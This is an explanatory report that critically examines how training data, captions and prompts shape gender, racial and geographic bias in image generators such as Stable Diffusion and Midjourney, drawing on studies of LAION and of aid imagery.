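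They tested CLIP for bias and found that it placed pictures of men closer to pictures of science, engineering and careers, and pictures of women closer to pictures of arts, caregiving and family. The test used CLIP's image encoder, but Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder, so the result is more relevant to their search than to the model's output. They conclude that the shift between training and generated pictures is hard to attribute to any one component.

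### People type short prompts

The matched comparison explains much of the amplification but does not excuse it, because people still see the amplified results. Someone who wants a picture of an engineer for a leaflet will type "an engineer" or something close to it. In the paper's example, one in ten of the resulting pictures shows a woman, although women make up one in four of the engineers in the training pictures.

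Leaving out gender means something different in a caption than in a prompt. A caption that says only "mechanic" is weak evidence that the picture shows a man, because caption writers mention gender more often when the mechanic is a woman. But a user who types "mechanic" gives no such evidence about the picture they want. The model can't distinguish the two cases and processes the prompt like a caption, so its images can match the training data and still not match the request.

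If the captions are the cause, rewriting them should help, and Seshadri and colleagues suggest making training captions more like the prompts people type. In the example with 25 women and 75 men, suppose developers added a second copy of every picture with a plain caption that leaves out gender. The plain captions would then cover 33 women and 127.5 men, raising the women's share from 13 to about 21 per cent. Replacing every caption with a plain one would raise it to 25 per cent, but the model would no longer learn what "female mechanic" means.

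Neither change would produce an equal split. Seshadri and colleagues note that merely preserving the skew of the data may also be undesirable, and their measure does not determine how many engineers should be women.

### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the matched comparison on a model trained with machine-written captions, which many newer generators use. Web authors' reasons for mentioning a mechanic's sex do not apply to a captioning program, so the gap between 68 and 30 per cent might shrink or disappear in such a model.

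Kim and colleagues came closest to repeating the image-generation half of the experiment, using 33 of the same occupations and the "face" prompt in their guidance study. At the worst guidance scale for each occupation, the share of women was on average 32.5 points away from 50 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 43 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 44.3 for FLUX.2, which is equivalent to a split of about 94 to 6. The newer models are further from equality on this test, but without their training images it is impossible to tell whether they amplify imbalances more or learned from more lopsided data.

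Most other recent audits use workforce statistics. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compares how far generated images and labour data each are from an equal gender split. Seshadri and colleagues make a similar comparison using training pictures instead of labour data. Runway's Gen-4 exaggerated the imbalance in US jobs by 43.81 per cent, while two Amazon models, Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2, were more balanced than the workforce. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) also covers everyday activities, testing five models with 3,217 gender-neutral prompts. The images showed mostly women in scenes of care and mostly men in technical or physical work.

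*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that women made up 17 per cent of the teachers drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 31 per cent of the hair stylists drawn by its successor SDXL. In the US workforce, women are 74 per cent of teachers and 92 per cent of hair stylists. By contrast, in Seshadri and colleagues' pictures from version 1.4, women were a majority of teachers with every prompt and at least 94 per cent of hairdressers. The audits tested different models, and the stricter adult-content filter described earlier may have removed women from version 2's training data. But given the four results for "attorney", different prompts are just as likely an explanation.

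*How far can bias go?* (2024), the nearest parallel with known training data, studies text. It compares how often women appear with each occupation in a sample of Dolma, the training text of the language model OLMo 7B, to how often they do in the model's output. The basic model underrepresented women more than its data did, and a version further trained on instructions did so less. Writers of ordinary text also have reasons to mention a woman's sex in some jobs and not in others, so part of that amplification could have the same cause as the missing female mechanics.

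## Labelling every person in LAION-400M

A sample of 500 captions per occupation gives only rough figures for each job and none for people outside those jobs. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach et al., ICLR 2026) labels nearly 200 million people across all of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and tests how well the resulting counts predict the people that Stable Diffusion generates.

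Earlier audits had labels for far fewer people, and not always for people in the model's own training data. Garcia and colleagues, for example, had workers label part of Google Conceptual Captions. They then gave Stable Diffusion 4,614 captions from that dataset and labelled 100 of the resulting pictures by hand. When the caption used a neutral word such as "person", 47.4 per cent of the people were men and 35.5 per cent women. But Stable Diffusion had learned from LAION, so they couldn't use the Google labels to measure how closely the model followed its training pictures.

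### Three models that have to agree

LAION distributes only the web addresses of its images, and some of these stop working. By September 2022, 90.7 per cent of the original pairs were still available. Girrbach and colleagues ran the object detector YOLO11 on these images, and it drew about 277 million boxes around people. They discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. That left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images.

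A box in a web picture may contain two people or only somebody's back, so the researchers trained their own gender classifier. They first used three vision-language models to label the same 3 million boxes as "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear". They kept 25,000 boxes for each label, nearly all of which had been given the same label by all three models, and trained the classifier, a smaller model, on these. They then used it to label the whole dataset.

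Labelling race took an extra step, in which the researchers searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, some of them offensive, and took a million people for each of seven groups. They kept a person in the training set only if all three models assigned the group that the caption indicated. They kept 33.5 per cent of the people whose captions indicated the Black group, but only 2.7 per cent for the Latino group. The people they kept probably look the way outsiders expect members of the group to look. A classifier trained on them may recognise a Middle Eastern man more readily in a white robe and headscarf than in a suit, which would strengthen the measured links between some groups and traditional or religious settings.

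| Step | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people | One person's check of 200 images | 82.5% fully correct, 10% with a box around something else, 7.5% with someone missing |
| Gender | 10,000 held-out boxes | 97.2% correct |
| Gender | Labels from Garcia and colleagues | 95% correct |
| Gender | FACET, another labelled dataset | 90% correct |
| Race | 20,000 held-out boxes | 87.3% correct |
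| Race | Two people's labels for 648 images | Agreement of 0.638 (0.654 between the two people) |

(In the last row, complete agreement would be 1.)

The held-out figures overstate the classifiers' accuracy, because the test boxes were also mostly ones on which the models had agreed. On the 648 images, a harder test, the gender classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes labelled a mostly hidden person male or female, apparently from the clothes, where the human labellers chose "unclear". As with CLIP and hard hats, such guesses could make the data look more stereotyped than they are. The race classifier agreed with the human labellers almost as well as they agreed with each other, so a better classifier could hardly score much higher on this test.

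### Who is in the pictures

The classifier labelled about 42 per cent of the boxes around detected people as male and 35 per cent as female. In the rest, it found both sexes or could not determine the sex. Women are therefore about 45 per cent of the people with a definite label, compared with 36 per cent in Garcia and colleagues' sample. A model that copied LAION's overall proportions would draw nearly as many women as men, so the strong skews for particular jobs must come mostly from how men and women are distributed across captions.

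White people are the largest labelled group, at about 28 per cent of detected people. More than half of the detected people have no clear race label, and White people make up at least 56 per cent of those who do. Their true share is probably higher, because the classifier put White people in the "unclear" category more often than it did others.

The captions also overrepresent some countries. Among images that show a person, about 603,000 have captions that mention the United States and 602,000 have captions that mention India, which has roughly four times as many inhabitants. Captions mention countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia less often than their populations would suggest. They mention China more often than any other country, but only 24 per cent of the images with those captions show a person. Perhaps many of the others show products.

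LAION's mix of people seems fairly typical of web image collections. When the researchers ran the same programs on CC12M, a set of 12 million web images, they found similar proportions, with a somewhat larger share of White people.

Garcia and colleagues argue that collecting images automatically leads to a worse imbalance in gender and skin tone than choosing and annotating them by hand. They compare Google Conceptual Captions, which was collected automatically, with MSCOCO, which was annotated by hand. An earlier study had labelled 47.4 per cent of the people in MSCOCO as men and 23.7 per cent as women, a gap of 23.7 percentage points, compared with 28.5 in the Google collection. The gap for skin tone is also smaller in MSCOCO, at 52.9 points compared with 64.

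But nearly three in ten people in MSCOCO have no gender label, which shrinks any gap measured in percentage points. Among people with a label, women make up 33 per cent in MSCOCO and 36 per cent in the Google collection, and people with darker skin make up 12 and 16 per cent. By this measure, the automatically collected Google pictures are slightly more balanced. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that hand-picking images balances the people in them.

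### Counts and associations

A group can be a small part of a dataset and still be common in pictures of one subject. The usual measure of such a link is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(g, t) = log [ P(g, t) / (P(g) · P(t)) ]

Here P(g) is the share of people who belong to group g, P(t) is the share who appear in pictures of topic t, and P(g, t) is the share for whom both are true. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means the group and topic occur together less often than chance would predict.

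Suppose a dataset shows 1,000 people, 50 of them in military pictures.

| Group | People | Expected in military pictures | Actually there | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Middle Eastern | 100 | 5 | 15 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| Everyone else | 300 | 15 | 11 | 0.73 | −0.31 |

The White group supplies the most people in military pictures, yet its association with the military is negative. A model that fitted these data perfectly would make 48 per cent of its soldiers White. It would also produce a military picture for 15 per cent of requests for "a Middle Eastern person", compared with 4 per cent for "a White person". An audit that uses only prompts naming roles, such as "a soldier", can miss this difference.

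Girrbach and colleagues looked for captions containing any of 63 crime words, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "terrorist". The images with these captions showed men 1.57 times as often as expected, Black people 1.51 times as often and Middle Eastern people 3.06 times as often.

These percentages are hard to compare because a large group has less room to be overrepresented. If men are 42 per cent of the people in a dataset, a topic that showed only men would show them 138 per cent more often than expected. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the people would appear 206 per cent more often than expected in crime pictures if it made up about 6 per cent of the people in them. The Middle Eastern figure could therefore reflect a fairly small number of images.

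A crime word in a caption also doesn't establish what the person in the picture did. A caption about an arrest may accompany a photograph of the suspect, the victim or the police officer. A few words on the list are also ambiguous. "Battery" probably matches some captions for phone accessories, and "assassin" some for video games. An image generator can't reliably tell these cases apart either, so the association may be harmful even where each caption is accurate.

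The tone of the captions shows a similar pattern. Among captions that weren't neutral, a sentiment-analysis program rated 40 per cent of those for pictures of Middle Eastern people as negative, the highest share of any racial group. The share was 33 per cent for pictures of men and 21 per cent for pictures of women. But a hate-speech detector gave higher scores to captions for pictures of women, so the lower negative share doesn't mean the captions treat women better. Many of the detector's highest scores went to sexual content. It was trained specifically to detect hatred of women and immigrants, which may explain some of the difference.

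For topics other than crime, the researchers used machine-written descriptions of each person instead of web captions. They ran these descriptions through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks its input into recurring features, and matched the features to a list of 2,392 topics. They then ranked the topics by PMI for each combination of sex and race.

| Group | Some of the highest-ranked topics |
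|---|---|
| Black men | Basketball, American football, assault |
| Middle Eastern men | Islam, firearms, the military |
| Southeast Asian men | Buddhism, martial arts, work |
| White men | Men's health, ice hockey, ageing |
| Black women | Poverty and hunger, skin conditions |
| South Asian women | Hinduism, traditional dance, Bollywood |
| White women | Beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

Girrbach and colleagues note that the topics for White people are often generic, such as health and flowers, and take this as a sign that the dataset treats White people as the default. The topics fit that reading, but the low PMI scores for White people add little support, because a large group can't reach a high PMI with anything.

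The patterns match the topics only roughly. "Java (programming language)" ranks high for Southeast Asian people because the descriptions are about the island of Java, and "curling" ranks second for Black women, probably because the descriptions mention curly hair. Stable Diffusion also did not train on these descriptions. The ranking is best used as a guide to what the pictures contain, not as a measurement of what the model learned.

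### Why scarcity is not the whole problem

*BiasIG* (2026) argues that a shortage of people from some groups in the training data, a common explanation for biased pictures, cannot by itself explain the bias seen in practice. If a model drew few Black people only because its training data contained few, it should draw few of them for every prompt, flattering or not. A model that draws them rarely for "a rich person" but often for "a poor person" must have learned to associate the group with poverty. *BiasIG* calls the uniform shortage "ignorance" and the learned association "discrimination".

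To tell them apart, the benchmark uses pairs of opposite prompts and a score that starts at 0.5. For each group, it compares the group's share of the generated people with its share of a reference population. If the group is too rare for both prompts, or too common for both, the score falls towards ignorance. If it is too rare for one and too common for the other, the score rises towards discrimination. The size of each step depends on

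(p − p′)² + (q − q′)²

where p and q are the generated shares for the favourable and unfavourable prompt, and p′ and q′ are the corresponding reference shares. If the reference share is 20 per cent for both prompts, a model that draws the group 10 per cent of the time for "rich" and 8 per cent for "poor" moves the score down by 0.024. One that draws it 5 per cent of the time for "rich" and 45 per cent for "poor" moves the score up by 0.085. (The benchmark also multiplies each step by a weight, which is left out here.)

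All eight models tested scored on the discrimination side of the scale, between 0.625 and 0.657. PixArt-Σ, which was trained on a much smaller dataset than the others, deviated most from the reference populations overall, but its discrimination score was typical at 0.649. *BiasIG* takes this as evidence that associations depend on the content of the training data, not its quantity.

The score is probably too lenient. Suppose a model draws a group 2 per cent of the time for "rich" and 15 per cent for "poor", when the reference share is 20 per cent. Both figures are too low, so the benchmark counts this as ignorance, even though the model draws the group more than seven times as often for "poor" as for "rich". The score is more likely to miss such a link when the group is rarer in the output.

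Middle Eastern people are a small group in LAION-400M, yet crime words appear in their captions at three times the expected rate. This may partly reflect a shortage of ordinary pictures of Middle Eastern people, such as someone cooking or waiting for a bus. Adding such pictures would weaken the association with crime, while adding more pictures in the same proportions as before would leave it unchanged.

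Larger datasets from the same source are therefore unlikely to fix the problem, and the available evidence suggests that they don't. In an earlier audit that Girrbach and colleagues cite, Birhane and other researchers found that hateful captions were more common in a sample of LAION-2B, a later set of about two billion image-text pairs, than in a sample of LAION-400M. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) then compared CLIP models of the same design, some trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B.

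The researchers used portraits of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender. All had neutral expressions and wore the same grey T-shirt. Each model matched every portrait with the closest of eight captions. One was "a photo of a human being", and the others replaced "human being" with "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". The table shows the percentage of men that a smaller and a larger model matched with "criminal".

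| Model and training data | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (ViT-B-16), LAION-400M | 89.0 | 84.1 | 62.6 | 41.8 |
| Smaller (ViT-B-16), LAION-2B | 49.5 | 38.5 | 26.9 | 9.6 |
| Larger (ViT-L-14), LAION-400M | 12.4 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| Larger (ViT-L-14), LAION-2B | 77.4 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 28.9 |

More data reduced the "criminal" labels in the smaller model and greatly increased them in the larger one. Birhane and colleagues stress the increase, which looks less dramatic beside the changes in other labels. For Black men, the larger model's score for "criminal" rose by 63 points while its score for "suspicious person" fell by 65, so one insulting label mostly replaced another. The deterioration is clearer for women, as the larger model's score for "human being" fell by 56 points for White women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women.

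Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels could reverse such results, and say their point is how hard it was to avoid a harmful outcome with standard settings. The datasets also differed in filtering as well as size. LAION's makers required an image-caption similarity of at least 0.3 for the smaller set, and lowered this to 0.28 for the later collection. The experiment is good evidence that five times as much web data doesn't reliably remove a stereotype, but weaker evidence that size itself makes stereotypes worse.

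### Predicting Stable Diffusion's pictures

Girrbach and colleagues used the labels for every person in LAION-400M to test whether a word's associations in the data predict the images a model generates for it. They took 3,710 social categories from two existing lists. The categories include occupations, roles such as "client" and "homeowner", and some adjectives. For each category, they found the captions that contained the word, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They left out words that appeared in fewer than 100 captions to avoid unreliable figures.

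They then asked Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 for "a picture of a" person in each category, and collected 100 images per category from each model, 742,000 in total. They kept only images that showed exactly one person whose sex was clear, and generated up to 500 images per category to find enough.

The share of women in the training data and the share in the generated pictures had a correlation of 0.80 for both models. A linear fit gave an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. This is a strong relationship for a predictor that ignores everything in a caption except one word.

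The researchers ran a similar test on CLIP models trained on LAION-400M itself. For each category, they measured whether the model's embedding of the word was closer to its embeddings of pictures of women or of men. In the model they show in detail, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on which pictures they used for the comparison, and was highest for pictures from LAION. Eleven other CLIP models showed the same trends.

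The test was inconclusive for race because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. The study therefore shows that Black and Middle Eastern people are associated with crime in the data, but not whether or how strongly Stable Diffusion reproduces those associations.

### What an R² of 0.64 means

R² measures how much better the line predicts the model's output than a single average would:

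R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

Compared with guessing the overall average share of women for every category, using the line reduces the sum of the squared errors by 64 per cent. The typical error shrinks by only 40 per cent, because the square root of the remaining 36 per cent is 60 per cent. If the generated shares typically differed from their average by 30 percentage points, they would still differ from the line by about 18. The line describes thousands of categories well but can be far off for any one of them.

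A high R² also doesn't show that the model copies its data faithfully. The table gives the share of women among the people that three invented models draw for five categories.

| Women in the training pictures | Faithful model | Exaggerating model | Model with fewer women throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 60% |
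| 90% | 90% | 99% | 80% |
| R² of the best line | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |

The exaggerating model follows the guidance formula at w = 2, on the assumption that it draws men and women equally often without a prompt. It makes every skew much worse, yet its R² is almost perfect because the line only becomes steeper. The last model lowers the share of women in every category by ten percentage points and still has an R² of 1. R² does not measure the line's slope or height, which are what show amplification.

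The abstract on the conference's website is therefore misleading when it says that co-occurrences can linearly explain 60 to 70 per cent of gender bias in the models. They account for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation between categories. If a model drew far too few women for every prompt, that shortfall would not affect the figure. The current paper says that a linear fit "predicts" the bias, which is a little better.

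The result is also a correlation. Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 were trained on parts of LAION-5B rather than on LAION-400M. LAION-5B is larger but was made in a similar way. The researchers expected the two datasets to have similar proportions, and the high correlation suggests they were right. But if one web dataset can substitute for another, the test can't tie the skew to the particular pictures the model learned from. Stable Diffusion's ready-made text encoder could also have supplied many of the same associations. To show that the training pictures cause the skew, someone would have to change them and retrain the model, as Maluleke and colleagues did with faces.

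Causation is still the most plausible explanation, since the output of those face generators did follow the mix of their training data. The LAION study shows that the relationship holds over a much wider range of words than the few dozen occupations in most audits.

The correlation is weaker within a narrow range of words. When the researchers tested CLIP on 59 crime words alone, it was still positive but low. They attribute this to the small number of words. Another reason is probably that every word except "felony" leans towards men in both the data and the model, which leaves little variation for a linear fit to explain.

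### The remaining third

Slightly more than a third of the variation between categories is left over, and chance accounts for little of it. With 100 pictures per category, sampling error is at most about five percentage points. If the shares typically differ from their average by 30 points, that would be less than 3 per cent of the variation. Errors in counting the rarer words add a similar amount.

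Exaggeration by the model is a more obvious possible explanation. Girrbach and colleagues think the true relationship is S-shaped, with the model pushing categories towards all women or all men. Guidance would have this effect, as the exaggerating model in the table shows. Other sampler settings could matter too. Roos and colleagues suspected that adding fresh noise during sampling would let a model produce rarer kinds of picture.

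But an S-shaped curve can't explain much of the missing third. A straight line fits even the strongly exaggerating model in the table with an R² of 0.98. When Girrbach and colleagues fitted curves to the real data, R² rose by only one to three percentage points. Most of the missing third comes from scatter, because categories with the same share of women in the data get different shares in the output. In particular, many categories that mostly show women in LAION still produce mostly men.

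Friedrich and colleagues had found similarly mixed results when they compared Stable Diffusion with LAION-5B. The model roughly matched the data for "coach", was more balanced than the data for "designer" and reversed the data's imbalance for "aide".

The text encoder might produce some of this scatter, if the pull towards men that Wu and colleagues found is stronger for some words than for others. That seems likely, because the encoder places each word near others with similar meanings, and "assistant" has different neighbours from "nurse". An equal pull on every word would only lower the line and leave R² unchanged.

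The simple count could also be comparing the wrong pictures. It includes every caption that contains a word, regardless of what the word means there or what else the caption mentions. Seshadri and colleagues removed much of the apparent amplification for occupations by matching captions to prompts, but nobody seems to have combined that matching with labels for the whole dataset. The count also treats a picture of six men as one picture of men, while the generated pictures always show one person, so the two sets of pictures may not be comparable for words that usually describe groups.

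Girrbach and colleagues suggest looking next at indirect links. The word "mechanic" might appear in captions with "engine" and "garage", and those words might appear with men in thousands of other captions that never mention a mechanic. A model could learn to draw male mechanics partly from these pictures, although a count of the word "mechanic" would miss them. This would help explain why categories with similar direct counts give different results, but it remains a hypothesis until someone measures the indirect links and checks whether accounting for them reduces the scatter.

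## Weddings, festivals and aid visits: what photographs of events teach a model

A portrait of an engineer shows a person with a job, while a photograph of a wedding or a medical visit also shows a place, an occasion and what people are doing for one another. A model can learn from such photographs who usually helps and who receives help. They are unusual training data because someone chose which events to photograph, which moments to keep and what captions to write.

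Let p(x) be how often a scene x happens, s(x) the chance that someone photographs it and puts the picture online, and c(y | x) the chance that the caption uses the words y. The pictures that a model learns from under those words then follow

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · s(x) · c(y | x)

Suppose local staff at a Kenyan clinic treat 980 patients a month and visiting volunteers treat 20. If pictures of 1 per cent of the local staff's consultations and half of the volunteers' consultations are posted online, there will be about ten pictures of each group. The volunteers will appear in half of the pictures despite treating only 2 per cent of the patients. They will appear in all of the pictures captioned "volunteer" if no picture of local staff uses that word. A model that reproduced these pictures perfectly would exaggerate the volunteers' share of the clinic's work, even though every photograph is genuine.

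### Black doctors and white children

In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens tried to reverse a familiar image from global health, in which a white doctor treats a suffering African child. They gave Midjourney 5.1 prompts such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children", and published a commentary in *The Lancet Global Health* that August. According to a summary by Oxford's Ethox Centre, the team unwittingly created hundreds of pictures of white saviours and Black suffering. Counts of the images appear in an NPR report, Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs treating white* (2023).

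| Request | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black African doctors treating white children | over 350 | Children almost always Black, doctors white in 22 |
| HIV patient receiving care | 150 | 148 Black patients, 2 white |
| Traditional African healers helping white children | 152 | 25 white men in beads and bold prints, one Black healer with a white child |

The first and third prompts state everyone's race, so the experiment tests whether a stereotype can override an instruction. White doctors appeared in only about 6 per cent of the first set, so the usual failure was a Black doctor with a Black child. Midjourney's images usually matched the instruction about the doctor but not the one about the patient. The pictures therefore link Black children with needing care more strongly than they link white people with medicine.

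Aid photographs may not explain all of the failure. Image generators often attach an adjective to the wrong noun, and Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and white suffering children when asked for each separately. But swapped colours can't explain every failure, because then every failed image would show a white doctor. The word "African" could also have affected everyone in the picture. Asking for Black British doctors with white children would test that, and asking for white doctors with Black children would show whether the model handles the familiar arrangement better. The published counts include neither control, and Alenichev told NPR that the work was not a rigorous study.

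The HIV prompt does leave race open. About two-thirds of people with HIV live in sub-Saharan Africa, so a mostly Black set of patients is not surprising, but 99 per cent is well above any plausible worldwide share. The way organisations choose medical pictures may contribute. PetaPixel's *People of Color* (2023), a republished account of a study of global health documents, contrasts photographs of people in poorer countries receiving care, sometimes in distress, with pictures from richer countries that were often staged with actors. If photographers have easier access to real patients in Africa than in Europe, that alone will put more African patients in a model's training data.

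The surroundings were stereotyped too. Some images generated from the prompt "doctors help children in Africa" showed giraffes and elephants beside the doctors, and in one an elephant seemed to be the doctor. In *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) trace this to decades of safari advertising, films and aid campaigns, which they call a "vast visual substrate" for image generators. In less than a minute, they found a website that offered volunteers both village visits in Kenya and elephants in Ghana. On this account, "Africa" would connect pictures of clinics to pictures of wildlife, much like the indirect link that Girrbach and colleagues proposed for mechanics and garages. The explanation is plausible, but they concede that the training datasets are "notoriously opaque", and their evidence that similar pictures are common doesn't establish that Midjourney learned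 from them.

Later reruns don't settle the matter. Bond's *Can community-led AI transform humanitarian communication?* (2025) reports "measurable improvement" from rerunning the same prompts in October 2024 but gives no counts. It takes this as a sign that representation in the training data matters. But a newer version of Midjourney could also have improved by following prompts more closely, without any new photographs of Black doctors.

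Bond also suggests paying 50 community organisations to generate 500 pictures a week each. That would be 1.3 million pictures a year, about a third of one per cent of a dataset the size of LAION-400M. They could still make up a large share of the pictures whose captions mention aid in Africa, and that share matters more for prompts about the subject. But pictures made with today's generators would repeat those generators' defaults wherever the prompts didn't specify a detail.

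The Nigerian film-maker Malik Afegbua got around Midjourney's defaults without retraining it. When he asked for elegant African men on a runway, he got "very tattered-looking, poverty-stricken people". He then supplied about 40 pictures of his own, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows, and got the images he wanted of older people modelling fine fabrics. The generator could produce such images, but was unlikely to do so from a text prompt alone.

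### The white volunteer

In December 2025 the Guardian reported a similar pattern in Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, also called Gemini 3 Pro Image. For the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa", it almost always produced a white woman surrounded by Black children, and some of the pictures included charity logos. The prompt doesn't mention the volunteer's race or sex, so the model supplied both by default.

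Google DeepMind says on its product page that it filters and labels its data extensively to minimise harmful content, and that it evaluates representation. A filter for harmful content would have little reason to remove a photograph of a white woman holding a child's hand. The stereotype comes from how often such pictures occur compared with pictures of local volunteers, and a filter that judges one image at a time can't detect that.

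Charities' own advertising seems an unlikely source for the scene, because the best count of it found few examples. In *Charity Representations of Distant Others*, Girling and Adesina (2024) collected advertisements from 17 British weekend newspapers between March and August 2021. They coded 541 images of people in advertisements for international causes, of which 306 were set in Africa. The most common subject was a single child from a poorer country (94 images), followed by a mother and child (61). Only four, fewer than 1 per cent, showed a "leader" from a rich country, such as a doctor or an aid worker, with a child from a poorer one.

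Local professionals appeared more often than foreign ones. About 20 per cent of the images showed leaders from poorer countries, many of them doctors and nurses, and 15 per cent showed leaders or celebrities from richer ones. The advertisements do match the generator's volunteer in gender, as 56 of the rich-country leaders were women and 16 were men.

The comparison is rough, because Girling and Adesina coded people by country rather than race, often could not tell where a doctor came from, and studied newspaper advertisements rather than captioned web pictures. Even so, a model whose only pictures of aid were these advertisements would rarely produce the scene that Nano Banana Pro produced almost every time. Volunteer-travel websites and the snapshots volunteers post are likelier sources. Alenichev and colleagues mention a blog that collected such pictures from dating profiles. Captions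 on volunteer pictures are also more likely to include the word "volunteer", while a newspaper appeal names a famine or a disease.

The advertisements also show how much a few decisions can shape a collection of event pictures. Of the 41 images from Kenya, 40 came from one Christian Aid leaflet about a drought. The researchers classed 62 images as "pitiful", meaning that people were visibly suffering, and 60 of those were the same three pictures, counted each of the 20 times that newspapers carried one Sightsavers leaflet. Likewise, a picture that appears on 20 websites counts 20 times in a training set unless the developer removes near-duplicates, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2.

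Charities have changed the pictures they choose. Children from poorer countries made up 42 per cent of the people shown in 2005–06, according to an earlier study, and 21 per cent in 2021. An earlier count found pitiful images in 34 per cent of British charity advertisements from 2011 to 2014, compared with 11 per cent of images in 2021, though the first figure is a share of advertisements and the second a share of images. Oxfam's *Is poverty porn a thing of the past?* questions whether the 2021 data justify much optimism. Any improvement also reaches models slowly, because the older photographs remain online and in web datasets.

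The emphasis on Africa has also persisted. Civil Society's *Africa overrepresented in aid charities’ direct mail campaigns, research finds* (2025) reports on 589 images in 31 mailings from nine British charities. The researchers found Africa over-represented relative to the countries where the charities work. This comparison is more informative than one with a world map, because a charity that works mostly in Africa has good reason to show it.

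Generated pictures now circulate alongside the photographs. The World Health Organization confirmed to NPR that it had used Midjourney for an anti-tobacco campaign with a Black child in dirty clothes. Stock-photo sites sell other generated pictures. e-mc2.gr's *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies*, a copy of a Guardian report, quotes the caption "Caucasian white volunteer provides medical consultation to young black children in African village". If developers train on such pictures, the stereotypes of one generator become training data for the next. But because this caption names the volunteer's race, it should affect the prompt "volunteer" less than a caption that leaves race out. Pictures of "female mechanics" likewise have less effect on the prompt "mechanic".

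### Whose wedding is "a wedding"?

People in every country photograph their own weddings, festivals and houses, whereas aid pictures show one continent to the rest of the world. In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate how well generated scenes matched their surroundings, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a great extent). DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion generated the scenes from ten common nouns, with and without a country in the prompt. The nouns came from a caption dataset and were city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen.

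| Participants from | No country in prompt | Their country in prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 | 1.24 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

As the last column shows, adding "in the United States" hardly improved the match for Americans, which suggests the models were already drawing something close to American scenes. The gain for Japan was eight times as large. Both models could draw a fairly convincing Japanese street or kitchen, but only did so when the prompt specified one. South Africa had a small gain and a low final score, so the models seem to have lacked suitable pictures as well as the tendency to use them.

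Captions probably contribute to the default, as they do for jobs. If Americans name their country less often than other people do, American weddings will be overrepresented among the pictures captioned only "wedding".

India's high score fits this account if many Indians caption pictures in English for other Indians, who don't need to be told the country. In LAION-400M, captions of pictures with people mention India about as often as the United States. Once the prompt named the participants' own country, people in Mexico and Britain gave higher scores than Indians did, so the Indian participants were not simply generous.

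Basu and colleagues found no relation between a country's score and its income per head, but they found a correlation of 0.64 between score and population. They suggest that the training data may contain many images from residents of populous countries. Much of the correlation comes from India and the United States, the two most populous countries in the sample. Without them, it falls to about 0.4 on recent population figures.

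The study has many raters but few pictures. Each participant's score for a model's default rests on two pictures per noun, so two unusual weddings could shift it. The choice of nouns also matters, because if the default flag was American, flags alone could add up to 0.4 points to the gap between the United States and any other country. Houses don't have that problem, and their gap is still large. DALL·E 2's default houses scored 3.95 in the United States and Canada and 2.09 elsewhere.

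The researchers invited people from 88 countries but got enough responses from only 27. South Africa was the only African country among them, so the study can't show how well the models' default scenes match the rest of a continent that aid pictures portray so often. Automatic scoring would have avoided the need for participants, but when the researchers used CLIP to choose the more representative of two images, it agreed with people only 52.4 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. *GeoDiv* (2026) proposes a newer framework for measuring geographical diversity.

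Participants compared the generated images with their own surroundings, not with the training images. Their scores show where the model's defaults fit best, but they don't directly connect a generated house to a training photograph or show how the defaults arose.

### A Japanese office worker in two stages

The Tokyo company rinna came closer to testing the cause by changing a model's training pictures. In 2022 it trained Stable Diffusion further on about 100 million images with Japanese captions, including the Japanese part of LAION-5B, according to the model card for *japanese-stable-diffusion*. Sawada, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Release of Pre-Trained Models for the Japanese Language* that the company's broader aim was to widen access to AI in a field where most released models specialise in English.

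In the first stage of training, rinna trained a new Japanese text encoder from scratch and left the network that draws the pictures unchanged. In the second, it trained both together. The company's account, *Japanese Stable Diffusion*, illustrates the difference with the prompt "サラリーマン 油絵" ("salary man, oil painting"), which uses the ordinary Japanese term for a salaried office worker. The model drew a businessman with a Japanese face only after the second stage.

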